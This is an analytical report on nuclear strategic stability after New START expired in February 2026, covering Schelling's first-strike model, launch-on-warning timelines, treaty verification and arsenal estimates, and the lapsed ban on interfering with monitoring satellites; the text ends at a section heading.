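# Strategic stability when arms control, early warning and nuclear command systems weaken together

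## What strategic stability means and what it depends on

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities but neither could be sure its own bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack. The idea later shaped the arms control treaties between the two countries. New START, the last treaty to cap their long-range nuclear forces, lapsed on 5 February 2026.

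Strategic stability includes crisis stability, which concerns the incentive to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, which concerns the incentive to build more or different weapons in peacetime. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that these are one problem on different timescales. A government that fears a nuclear attack in a crisis can fire first within minutes, put its forces on alert and scatter them within hours or days, move existing weapons to better positions within months, or build new ones within years.

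No state has yet fired nuclear weapons out of this fear, but Acton finds cases of the slower reactions. On 18 October 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao ordered a nuclear alert because he thought a Soviet attack was imminent. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that American officials had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis, which seems to be part of why he sent missiles to Cuba. Acton suspects that a similar worry lay behind China's build-up when he wrote, though he could not separate it from bureaucratic motives.

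### Narrow and broad definitions

Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START talks, noticed that people use "strategic stability" in three ways. In the narrowest sense, it means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. In a broader sense, it means that there is no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. In the broadest sense, it means that states across a region or the world live in peace and harmony.

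The narrow sense has the strongest diplomatic basis. According to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), it closely follows a text that Washington and Moscow agreed on 1 June 1990, the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library). In it, the two governments undertook to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, put fewer warheads on each missile and give priority to weapons that could survive an attack. Putting fewer warheads on each missile makes it a less tempting target. One or two incoming warheads can destroy all ten on a ten-warhead missile, but if those ten are spread over ten missiles, the attacker has to use at least as many warheads as it destroys.

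Governments have not kept to this meaning. Acton found that the United States used the term fairly consistently in its narrow sense. Russian officials also included the balance of conventional forces, which belongs to the broader sense. Much of the Chinese literature held that stability presupposes balance and symmetry, so the classic concept could not apply directly to the lopsided relationship between China and the United States. Yet Chinese diplomats regularly urged that disarmament should promote "international strategic stability". Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, goes further and says that no clear definition has ever emerged. He grants that the core idea, mutual vulnerability, was easy to understand: nobody would have reason to launch a first strike if the victim could always respond with unbearable damage.

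Several critics want a broader definition of strategic stability. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* argues for one, while accepting that nuclear specialists commonly use the narrow definition. Elbridge Colby, then an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, objected in a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) that a policy aimed only at reducing the risk of nuclear use can weaken deterrence of a major conventional war. Others have argued since the Cold War that the theory misidentifies the causes of war, because states fight over territory, ideology and power far more than over the characteristics of each other's missiles. Acton agrees about the causes but denies that this undermines the theory. Its defenders claim only that, once relations have broken down for some other reason, it would be much better if neither side felt pressed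 to fire for fear that the other was about to.

That reply seems right, and this report uses the narrow definition from here on. It isolates what treaties, warning systems and command arrangements can change. Under this definition, a stable relationship is not necessarily peaceful. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) interpret the war in Ukraine as a possible example. Russia and the Western powers do each other serious harm, but both hold back from nuclear use. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which confidence that nobody will use nuclear weapons can make fighting below that level look safer.

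### The fear of being struck first

The economist Thomas Schelling described the mechanism behind the theory in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side fears what the other fears. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition) introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, and that the other fears the same, which gives both a reason to shoot first.

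Schelling put the problem in a table in which each side can wait or strike. The numbers are the values one side places on each outcome, and the other side's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 1 | −0.5 |
| This side strikes | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best result for both sides, with a payoff of 1. Even a successful surprise attack yields only 0.5, so both sides would wait if each were certain that the other would.

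Suppose one side puts the probability of an attack by the other at P. Waiting brings 1 if no attack comes and −0.5 if one does, so on average it is worth (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5P. Striking is worth (1 − P) × 0.5 + P × 0, or 0.5 − 0.5P. At P = 0.2 waiting is better, by 0.7 to 0.4. At P = 0.6 striking is better, by 0.2 to 0.1. The two are equal when 1 − 1.5P = 0.5 − 0.5P, or P = 0.5. Above that threshold, a government will attack even if it prefers peace to every other outcome. If a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h, the threshold is 1 − h.

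The threshold falls as a side's forces become more vulnerable. Schelling's more general formula sets P/(1 − P) equal to the loss from striking when the other side would have waited, divided by the loss from waiting when the other side strikes. In the table both losses are 0.5, so the ratio is 1 and the threshold is one half. Suppose a side's missiles become easier to destroy on the ground, so that being struck first is now worth −2 to it instead of −0.5. The ratio falls to a quarter and the threshold to 0.2. The government will now attack on much weaker suspicion, even though neither side's intentions have changed.

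Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND economist, called this threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) calculates it as the value of peace minus that of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus that of being struck first. He assumes that a side that strikes gets the same result whatever the other was about to do. Under that assumption, Schelling's original numbers give a threshold of one third. Ellsberg's main example was a proposal to place unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would add only a little to American retaliation because a surprise attack could easily destroy them, but they would do great damage if the Americans fired first. Their chief effect would therefore be to worsen the Soviet position after an American first strike, which would lower the Soviet critical risk and make war more likely. Missiles on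 submarines have the opposite effect because they are hard to destroy and need not add much to a first strike.

By the same reasoning, *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) follows Schelling in calling a balance stable only if either side could still strike back after the other struck first.

All of these numbers are invented, and Ellsberg described his scheme as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". It shows the direction of a change's effect but little about its size. Acton adds that such models leave out panic, bad advice and misread signals because analysts found missile accuracy easier to quantify. He also thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt the all-out disarming strike in the table.

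Schelling asked whether fear of attack feeds on itself, and his answer was partly no. It does not when two calculating players both know the basic probabilities. Both sides attack if at least one of those probabilities is above the threshold, and otherwise both wait.

The spiral appears once he adds an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, instructions that reduce the first error increase the second. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will therefore tell its officers to act on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to accept weaker evidence too, and each adjustment tends to justify the next. Depending on the numbers, the process either levels off or keeps escalating. Both governments would be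 better off if both demanded stronger evidence before responding, but such an agreement would be hard to enforce because neither can observe how long the other will wait to be sure.

### What a leader relies on

In a crisis, a leader's choice between waiting and striking depends on four supports, each of which affects a different part of Schelling's problem.

The first is knowledge of the other side's forces. With it, a leader can estimate what a first strike could achieve, and so which numbers belong in the table. The 1990 joint statement provided for a yearly exchange of information on planned changes in strategic forces, and for verification by inspectors on the ground and by national technical means (a state's own remote monitoring assets, chiefly satellites). Counting alone does not establish how safe a balance is. Schelling points out that a side needs some minimum number of missiles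 to survive a first strike, so a low ceiling that looks attractive as disarmament may protect poorly against a surprise attack.

Strategic stability also depends on early warning. Satellites and radars detect missile launches and incoming warheads. On ordinary days they show that nothing is coming, a function that gets less attention, and a leader who trusts that information has little reason to act on rumour. Schelling drew from this the odd but sound conclusion that a rich state may do well to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system, because a nervous and poorly informed rival is dangerous to it.

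The third support is the nuclear command system, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. It must survive long enough to pass on orders to fire, carry them out, and never fire without them. These requirements can conflict when a government fears losing contact with its forces. It can give field commanders advance authority to launch, but this makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch easier. Ordinary confusion can also do harm. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off intruder alarms across the region. In Trinkunas and Lin's retelling, the wrong alarm sounded at Volk Field in Wisconsin, signalling that war had begun. An officer recognised the error before interceptors armed with nuclear weapons took off.

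Last, a leader needs a channel for asking questions. Washington and Moscow set up their direct link, the "hotline", in 1963. In Schelling's model, if the householder and the burglar could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have a reason to cheat. Schelling adds that this works only if both already have a clear view of how likely the other is to attack regardless. A leader who has no other way of judging whether a reassuring message is true has much less reason to rely on it.

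### From launch to decision

All four have to work very quickly, for example if Russia attacks the United States with land-based missiles. The real procedures are secret, and the times here are round public estimates.

An intercontinental missile fired at the United States takes about thirty minutes to arrive. Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines within the first minute or two. Warning officers then have a few minutes to judge whether the signal is real and how large the attack is, while senior commanders join a conference and aides find the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. By about the tenth minute the president may be hearing a first briefing. Ground radars can add independent evidence only when the warheads rise above their horizon, which may be at about this time or later. American missiles must leave their silos before the warheads arrive, and crews need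 several minutes to receive the order, check that it is genuine and fire. If the order has to go out by about the twentieth minute, the president has perhaps ten minutes to listen, ask questions and choose, and less if any earlier step has taken too long. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in ten to fifteen minutes, which leaves hardly any time to decide.

A state faces the deadline only if it wants to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. According to Acton, Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, and planners began developing options for launch on warning and delayed retaliation only in the early 1970s.

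Schelling's model also contains the case for launch on warning, which is that an enemy has little reason to aim at silos it expects to be empty when its missiles arrive. Let R be the probability that a warning system identifies an attack in time for the victim to respond. An attack identified in time becomes a simultaneous exchange, worth 0 to both sides, so the average value of attempting a surprise attack falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − R). If R is 0.9 on both sides, that value is only 0.05, and the threshold for striking first rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

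The argument against this arrangement is that a false alarm can now start the war. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each side has a 5 per cent chance of launching on a false alarm over some period. The chance that neither does is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, which leaves a roughly one-in-ten risk of war by mistake. The arrangement still counts as stable, because both sides are far below the threshold for a deliberate attack. A measure that removes the incentive to attack can therefore leave a great deal of danger. The short deadline makes this worse, because people under intense time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts, as Trinkunas and Lin note.

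A state with enough missiles on submarines or mobile launchers can wait before responding to a warning of attack, which is the best argument for doing without launch on warning. The argument holds only while the state believes that those forces, and its communication links to them, will survive. Trinkunas and Lin expect governments that lose this confidence to move towards launch on warning and towards giving field commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

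Leaders may create some of the danger deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, count launch-on-warning policies among the ways leaders limit their own choices to make a nuclear threat more believable. Schelling recommended manipulating risk like this in some of his writings and argued for stability in others, and Gavin thinks American policy has never resolved that tension.

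The dispute over launch on warning is about two probabilities that nobody has been able to measure. One is the chance that an enemy would attack if it expected to destroy the missiles in their silos. The other is the chance that a false alarm would get past every check in the time available.

### The claim to be tested

The situation since February 2026 has prompted the argument that several supports of strategic stability are failing together, and that their combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects. This is a stronger claim than that nuclear risks are high. The argument has four premises.

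1. Each support has weakened. New START's limits and inspections have lapsed, and so has its ban on interfering with the satellites that each side used to check the other's forces. The claim needs evidence of decline in early warning, in command systems and in communication between governments as well.

2. Each loss makes the others matter more. A leader who no longer knows what the other side has must lean harder on warning, for instance, and one who distrusts the warning must lean harder on a telephone call.

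3. AI tools add to the problem as they enter warning and command systems. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states will find automation more attractive the more they fear for their ability to retaliate, which would tie this premise to the first two. They also argue that good automation could improve reliability and give leaders more time, so the sign of the effect is itself in dispute.

4. No institution sees the whole. Bodies that watch treaties, satellites, command systems or AI may each judge their own part correctly and still miss what the parts do to one another.

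The argument depends most on the second premise. If that premise is false, the others describe separate problems, some of them serious, that governments could address one at a time.

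## What treaty limits and inspections told each side

New START gave the United States and Russia much of their knowledge of each other's forces. It capped the number of long-range weapons each country could deploy and gave each regular evidence of what the other had. A government can respect a limit that nobody can check, or open its bases to inspectors without accepting any limit. New START's verification stopped years before its caps expired, and the two losses have different effects.

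### The limits and how each side checked them

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning warheads on long-range weapons ready for use; 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers; and 800 launchers and bombers in all, whether deployed or not. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the last limit was there to prevent a country from keeping spare launchers in storage and quickly expanding its force by bringing them into service.

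Repeated satellite photographs of silos, submarines in port and bombers on runways give a good count of most of what the second and third limits covered. They do not show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so a missile in its silo looks the same with five warheads or with ten. Flight tests show at most how many warheads a type of missile can release. Inspectors have to examine a particular missile to learn how many it carries on a particular day.

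New START let each country inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, with ten of those inspections at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile. The hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said that an object was not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. The negotiators had also agreed on what equipment inspectors could bring, which included flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to *Nukes Without Limits?*, a set of expert interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations.

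Inspecting one missile out of dozens was useful because the hosts had already declared how many warheads each missile carried and did not know which one the inspectors would pick. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on half its missiles. One inspection has an even chance of exposing this, and three have a chance of 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. If the country cheats on only one missile in ten, even ten inspections will catch it only about 65 per cent of the time. Inspections could therefore rule out a large violation more reliably than a small one, which would also have mattered less.

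Between visits, the two sides exchanged full sets of data twice a year and about 2,000 notifications a year. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. If Russia moved a missile from its base to a repair plant, it had to report the move. The United States could then look for the missile by satellite, and an inspector might later read the number on its side. Either check could expose a false report. The treaty also banned interference with monitoring satellites and set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission to deal with disputes. The commission had to meet at least twice a year.

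### How the treaty came apart

Inspections stopped first, in 2020, when the two governments agreed to halt them as COVID-19 spread. The commission stopped meeting as well. The United States tried to restart both in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. Russia's last declaration covered its forces as of 1 September 2022. It listed 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, one warhead below the cap, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

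In February 2023 Russian President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine as a reason. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay within the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own treaty data and closing its bases to Russian inspectors. It still published one more total, for 1 March 2023, which *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) gives as 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers.

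The limits lasted another three years. The treaty permitted a single five-year extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the central limits for a year after expiry, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea. But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not. After the treaty expired, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, rejected the Russian offer in a statement and called New START a "bad deal".

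Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would still keep to the limits, but only as long as the United States did not exceed them. Six months after the treaty expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

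### Five warheads or ten

A rough calculation shows how the lack of inspections can affect an estimate. Russia has about 40 SS-18 missiles in silos, each able to carry ten warheads. It also has eight Borei-class submarines, each with 16 Bulava missiles that can carry six warheads apiece. One submarine is usually in maintenance, which leaves 112 Bulavas. In their table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), Kristensen and colleagues assume that Russia has loaded only five warheads on each SS-18 and four on each Bulava.

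| Missile | Number | Warheads at the assumed load | Warheads at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 40 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 40 × 10 = 400 |
| Bulava | 112 | 112 × 4 = 448 | 112 × 6 = 672 |
| Total | 152 | 648 | 1,072 |

The missiles, silos and submarines are the same in both columns. The difference is 424 warheads, more than a quarter of the old cap.

The lower column depends on the treaty in a less obvious way. Kristensen and colleagues inferred that an SS-18 carries five warheads by starting from Russia's declared total and working out how Russia could have spread its warheads to stay within the 1,550 limit. They still use the lower loads because Russia has promised to respect the limits, so their estimate now depends on a promise that either side can end.

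A military planner who has to make sure that the United States can retaliate will find it hard to justify preparing for the assumed warhead loads on Russia's missiles rather than full loads. The United States has 400 land-based missiles in silos and another 50 silos that it could refill. An attacker who aims two warheads at each of the 450 silos needs 900. At the assumed loads, all of Russia's land-based missiles carry about 892 warheads, slightly too few. At full load they carry 1,092, enough to aim two at every silo with almost 200 left over.

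Russian planners face the same problem with American missiles. Each American land-based missile carries one warhead, but about half of them could carry three, which would raise the total from 400 to 800. The missiles on American submarines carry four or five warheads on average and have room for eight. The Federation of American Scientists puts the realistic increase at sea at 400 to 500 warheads, roughly half the theoretical maximum. War planners want submarines to be able to fire a small number of warheads, which they could not do if every missile were full. Cautious Russian planners might still prepare for the maximum. If both sides plan this way, each has a reason to load more warheads, which would confirm the other's fears.

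Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff at the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that as intelligence agencies lose confidence in their estimates, they will give ranges instead of narrow figures, and that commanders faced with a range will ask for more weapons.

The real uncertainty was probably smaller than the full 424, because the US government used other sources of information after inspections stopped. In its report on 2024, after more than four years without an inspection, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit. Using national technical means, it nevertheless concluded with high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

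The uncertainty also grows only as fast as the forces can change. Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days. Adding warheads to all its submarines could take months, and changing the load on every land-based missile could take several years. The 2022 declaration was therefore still a fair guide to the land-based missiles in 2024, but it becomes less reliable each year.

The example is also more relevant to arms-race stability than to crisis stability. The extra 424 warheads would let Russia hit more targets on land and would give Congress a reason to fund a response. But even with every missile fully loaded, Russia could not carry out a disarming strike, because it could not destroy American submarines whose positions it does not know.

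### Forces since the treaty expired

Most public estimates of the three arsenals come from one small team at the Federation of American Scientists, which publishes them in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Two of the team's members also write the nuclear forces chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, so agreement between the two publications is not independent confirmation.

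*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 3,700 warheads available for military use. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) cites the Bulletin's figure of about 1,770 deployed warheads. The Russian figures come from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' report on Russia. The Chinese figures come from their *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) and from the SIPRI chapter *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

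| | Warheads available for military use | Deployed | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,770 | early 2026 |
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,796 | March 2026 |
| China | about 620 | perhaps 34 | January 2026 |

The American and Russian deployed totals are above 1,550, but this does not mean that either country has exceeded the old limits. New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, while Kristensen and colleagues count all the weapons stored at bomber bases. Even without bombers, their estimate for Russia is 1,596 warheads (892 on land and 704 at sea), 46 above the cap, yet they still think that Russia appears to be within the limit. Such estimates are too rough to establish whether a country is 3 per cent over the limit. Declarations and inspections came much closer to doing so.

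Outside analysts can check their estimates of Russia's arsenal against one official US figure. In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, put the arsenal at approximately 4,600 warheads, the first such American disclosure in more than three decades. Kristensen and colleagues then raised their figure for Russia's shorter-range weapons, which explains most of the increase over their 2025 total. The rise reflects better information and does not show that Russia built several hundred warheads in a year.

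There is little evidence of an actual build-up in the first months after the treaty expired. Nukewatch's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026), a campaign group's digest, relays a report that the United States flew a Minuteman III missile with two warheads on 3 March, as a test and not a deployment. Congress has provided $62 million for work after 1 March to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. Russia announced a successful test on 12 May of the Sarmat, the successor to the SS-18. Both countries are preparing to be able to add weapons, but neither has announced that it has passed the old limits.

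China has the fastest-growing arsenal of the nine nuclear powers and has never accepted a limit on it. It keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though far fewer warheads. The US Defense Department reported in December 2025 that the Chinese stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and that its growth had slowed, but the department still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

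Estimates of China's arsenal show how uncertain counting is when there have never been declarations or inspections. The forces that researchers could observe did not add up to the Pentagon's total of 600 warheads, so to match it they had to assign up to 160 warheads to new silos whose contents are uncertain. American forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon's count was in the low 200s. More recently, the arsenal has grown faster than American officials expected. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes an American senator who concludes from the recent underestimates that China will probably move faster still. The older overestimates would support the opposite conclusion. With evidence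 this poor, planners can choose which past errors to draw on, and underestimating is usually more politically damaging than overestimating.

### The agreements that remain

Some older US–Russian agreements did not expire with New START. A 1988 agreement requires each country to notify the other at least 24 hours before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to give the launch area and the expected area of impact. A 1989 agreement requires at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. The two countries send these notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which they agreed in 1987 to set up. The hotline between the leaders also remains.

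CFR noted when the treaty expired that the two countries were still sharing launch notifications. There is less public evidence that they still notify each other of exercises.

These launch-notification agreements make an officer less likely to mistake a test for an attack. They help early warning more than force-counting, because a launch notice does not show how many warheads a country's other missiles carry. China has had such an agreement with Russia since 2009 but has none with the United States. In September 2024 it warned the United States and France, among others, before firing an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island, but it did not warn Japan or the Philippines. American and Chinese officials held talks on nuclear weapons in November 2023, but China suspended such contacts the following year over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

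### How much was lost

Some American experts had come to call New START a "zombie" treaty because it was still legally in force but nobody could verify it. They are largely right that it no longer gave the United States much information. Most of that loss had happened by 2023, and the treaty's expiry added little to it. The remaining cap still had some value. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, argues that a formal agreement adds something to an informal understanding because both sides recognise that a violation matters. Both countries had also planned decades of new missiles and submarines on the assumption that the other would stay near the New START levels. A Russian promise that Lavrov can withdraw in a speech is a weaker basis for planning a submarine that will be in service for forty years.

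Critics also object that New START covered neither shorter-range nuclear weapons nor China. *America's Strategic Deterrent* (Peters, 2026), a chapter from the conservative Heritage Foundation, counts about ten times as many shorter-range weapons in Russia's arsenal as in the American one. Thomas DiNanno, the under-secretary of state for arms control, called this an "intolerable disadvantage" the day after the treaty expired. American planners now also want enough weapons to deter Russia and China at the same time. An earlier Heritage paper, *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal of 2050* (Peters, 2025), proposed about 4,625 deployed American weapons by mid-century, more than two and a half times the present number.

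The limits on long-range weapons were still useful despite these gaps. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START talks, also puts Russia's shorter-range weapons at the top of her list for a new negotiation, but she would have kept the old limits in the meantime. She warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could get ahead of it. The United States also has some time before China's arsenal could match its own. Even the Pentagon's 2022 projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, which it has not repeated since, is less than half the current American stockpile.

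The objection about China is still the hardest to answer, because it concerns an incentive that a two-country treaty cannot remove. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026), a commentary from a British defence institute, explains that the United States counts Russian and Chinese forces together when deciding how many weapons it needs, while Russia and China each compare the whole American force with their own. An increase that Washington sees as catching up therefore looks to Moscow and Beijing like a growing American lead. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official who favours a modest increase to cover new Chinese targets, accepts that the United States does not have to take the opportunity created by the treaty's end. Vaynman doubts that even a modest increase would help, since Russia and China could respond by increasing their own forces.

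The critics have a fairly strong case that an arms race will not follow in the next few years. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) considers an immediate Cold War-style race unlikely because both countries are now more confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. Industrial limits also prevent either country from building many new missiles soon. The Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late.

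The United States and Russia can both put more warheads on the missiles and bombers they have. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026), an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that each could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double its deployed forces within a few years. The first estimate is more plausible, since bombers are quick to arm and hundreds of weapons are already stored at their bases. Doubling would require nearly every missile to carry its full load, which the Federation of American Scientists considers highly unlikely. A gradual increase seems most likely, and its pace will depend partly on what each government believes the other is doing. Russia has promised to stay within the limits only as long as the United States does, but since 2023 it has had no American declarations or inspections to check against, so it has to rely mainly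 on its own satellites and other intelligence.

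## The ban on interfering with monitoring satellites

Until New START lapsed, Russia and the United States were each legally bound not to interfere with the satellites the other used to monitor nuclear forces. Successive treaties had imposed that duty continuously since 1972.

### What the rule said

The ban began with Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. In the text quoted by the American arms control analyst Michael Krepon, each country agreed to use its own national technical means to check the other's compliance, in line with international law. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other's means when they were used in this way, and not to defeat them by deliberate concealment.

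Article X of the *New START Treaty* was the last version of the ban. It obliged each party "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party", provided that those means were operating in accordance with the article. Its stated purpose was to verify compliance with that treaty. It also banned concealing missiles and launchers at test ranges, though each country could cover them at missile bases. The treaty did not define interference, but American officials took it to include destroying, blinding or jamming a satellite.

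The rule banned interference with monitoring satellites but not the weapons that could be used for it. The Soviet Union put an anti-satellite weapon into service in 1978, six years after signing the ABM Treaty, and Russia kept it in service until 1993. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) describes it as a satellite that flew towards its target on commands from the ground, found it with its own radar and destroyed itself nearby. (LEO is low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres.) Since 2018, Russia has given Peresvet lasers to five strategic missile divisions. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, updated in July 2026, claims that these lasers can hide missile deployments by blinding satellites. New START allowed Russia to own such lasers but not to use them against American satellites that were monitoring compliance with the treaty.

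The ban bound only the United States and Russia, and it probably did not cover commercial satellites, even those whose images a government buys. It was also in some doubt before it expired, because when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, it promised to keep respecting the treaty's limits but did not publicly extend that promise to satellites.

### The dispute over missile-warning satellites

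None of these treaties specifies whether the ban protected the satellites that watch for missile launches. Gleason and Riesbeck argued that it did in a 2020 paper for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space. Both governments chose not to list the satellites they used for verification, because a list would have exposed intelligence sources and made cheating easier to hide. Early-warning satellites detect test launches as well as attacks, and their data can reveal how a missile performs. GPS satellites also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions and help verify test bans. Without a list, each government in practice applied the ban to all of the other's military and intelligence satellites.

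The argument that the ban did not cover early-warning satellites rests on the treaty's wording. New START protected means of verification, and a satellite used to detect a surprise attack is not checking a limit on launchers. Soviet officials also tended to read such protection narrowly. In 1962 Moscow proposed a United Nations declaration that would have condemned the use of satellites to spy on foreign territory. Moscow accepted overflight for checking treaties in 1972, but in 1979 a scholar at the Soviet Academy of Sciences still argued that using satellites to gather other intelligence was illegal.

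Stein adds that Soviet anti-satellite programmes were meant to threaten America's few early-warning satellites, which would suggest that Moscow did not consider them off limits in a war. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the interceptor that entered service was built for low orbits, while the main American warning satellites were about 36,000 kilometres up.

The broad reading is better because anyone who jams a satellite's warning signal also cuts off its record of missile tests. But no court or treaty commission is known to have settled the point, so the protection depended on both governments continuing to act as if it existed.

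### The law that remains

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds China as well as Russia and the United States. Article IX requires each state to act with "due regard" for the interests of the others and to consult them before activities that could cause harmful interference. Gleason and Riesbeck report that many scholars think deliberate interference with another country's satellite would break this rule. They add that the rule is much vaguer than New START's ban on interference and has no defined procedure for settling disputes. Article IV, which forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, is more precise.

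The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Destroying a satellite would very probably count as force, but a few minutes of jamming probably would not. Lawyers disagree about many of the cases in between.

The rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, prohibit "harmful interference" with satellite signals and provide a way to resolve disputes. But they do not mention national technical means, as Breaking Defense's *US Missile Warning Sats Fair Game If No New START?* observed in 2019. They also leave governments wide freedom over military radio equipment and do not cover lasers. Russia's jamming across Europe has continued even though the agency, according to the U.S. Space Force, has called it "extremely worrisome and unacceptable".

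The most specific surviving agreement is the one Washington and Moscow signed on 30 September 1971, slightly before the non-interference rule, to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system or its communications, whenever such an event could create a risk of nuclear war. Unlike New START, the agreement names warning systems. It does not forbid interference, but the required notice gives the other side a chance to explain or deny responsibility.

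The 1971 agreement appears to be still in force. It has no expiry date, and neither government has announced its withdrawal. The 1988 agreement on notifying missile launches, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), reaffirms the 1971 obligations, and the two countries were still exchanging those launch notices when New START expired. The 1971 agreement does not bind China, and it does not cover reconnaissance satellites that have no role in early warning.

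### Ways to interfere with a satellite

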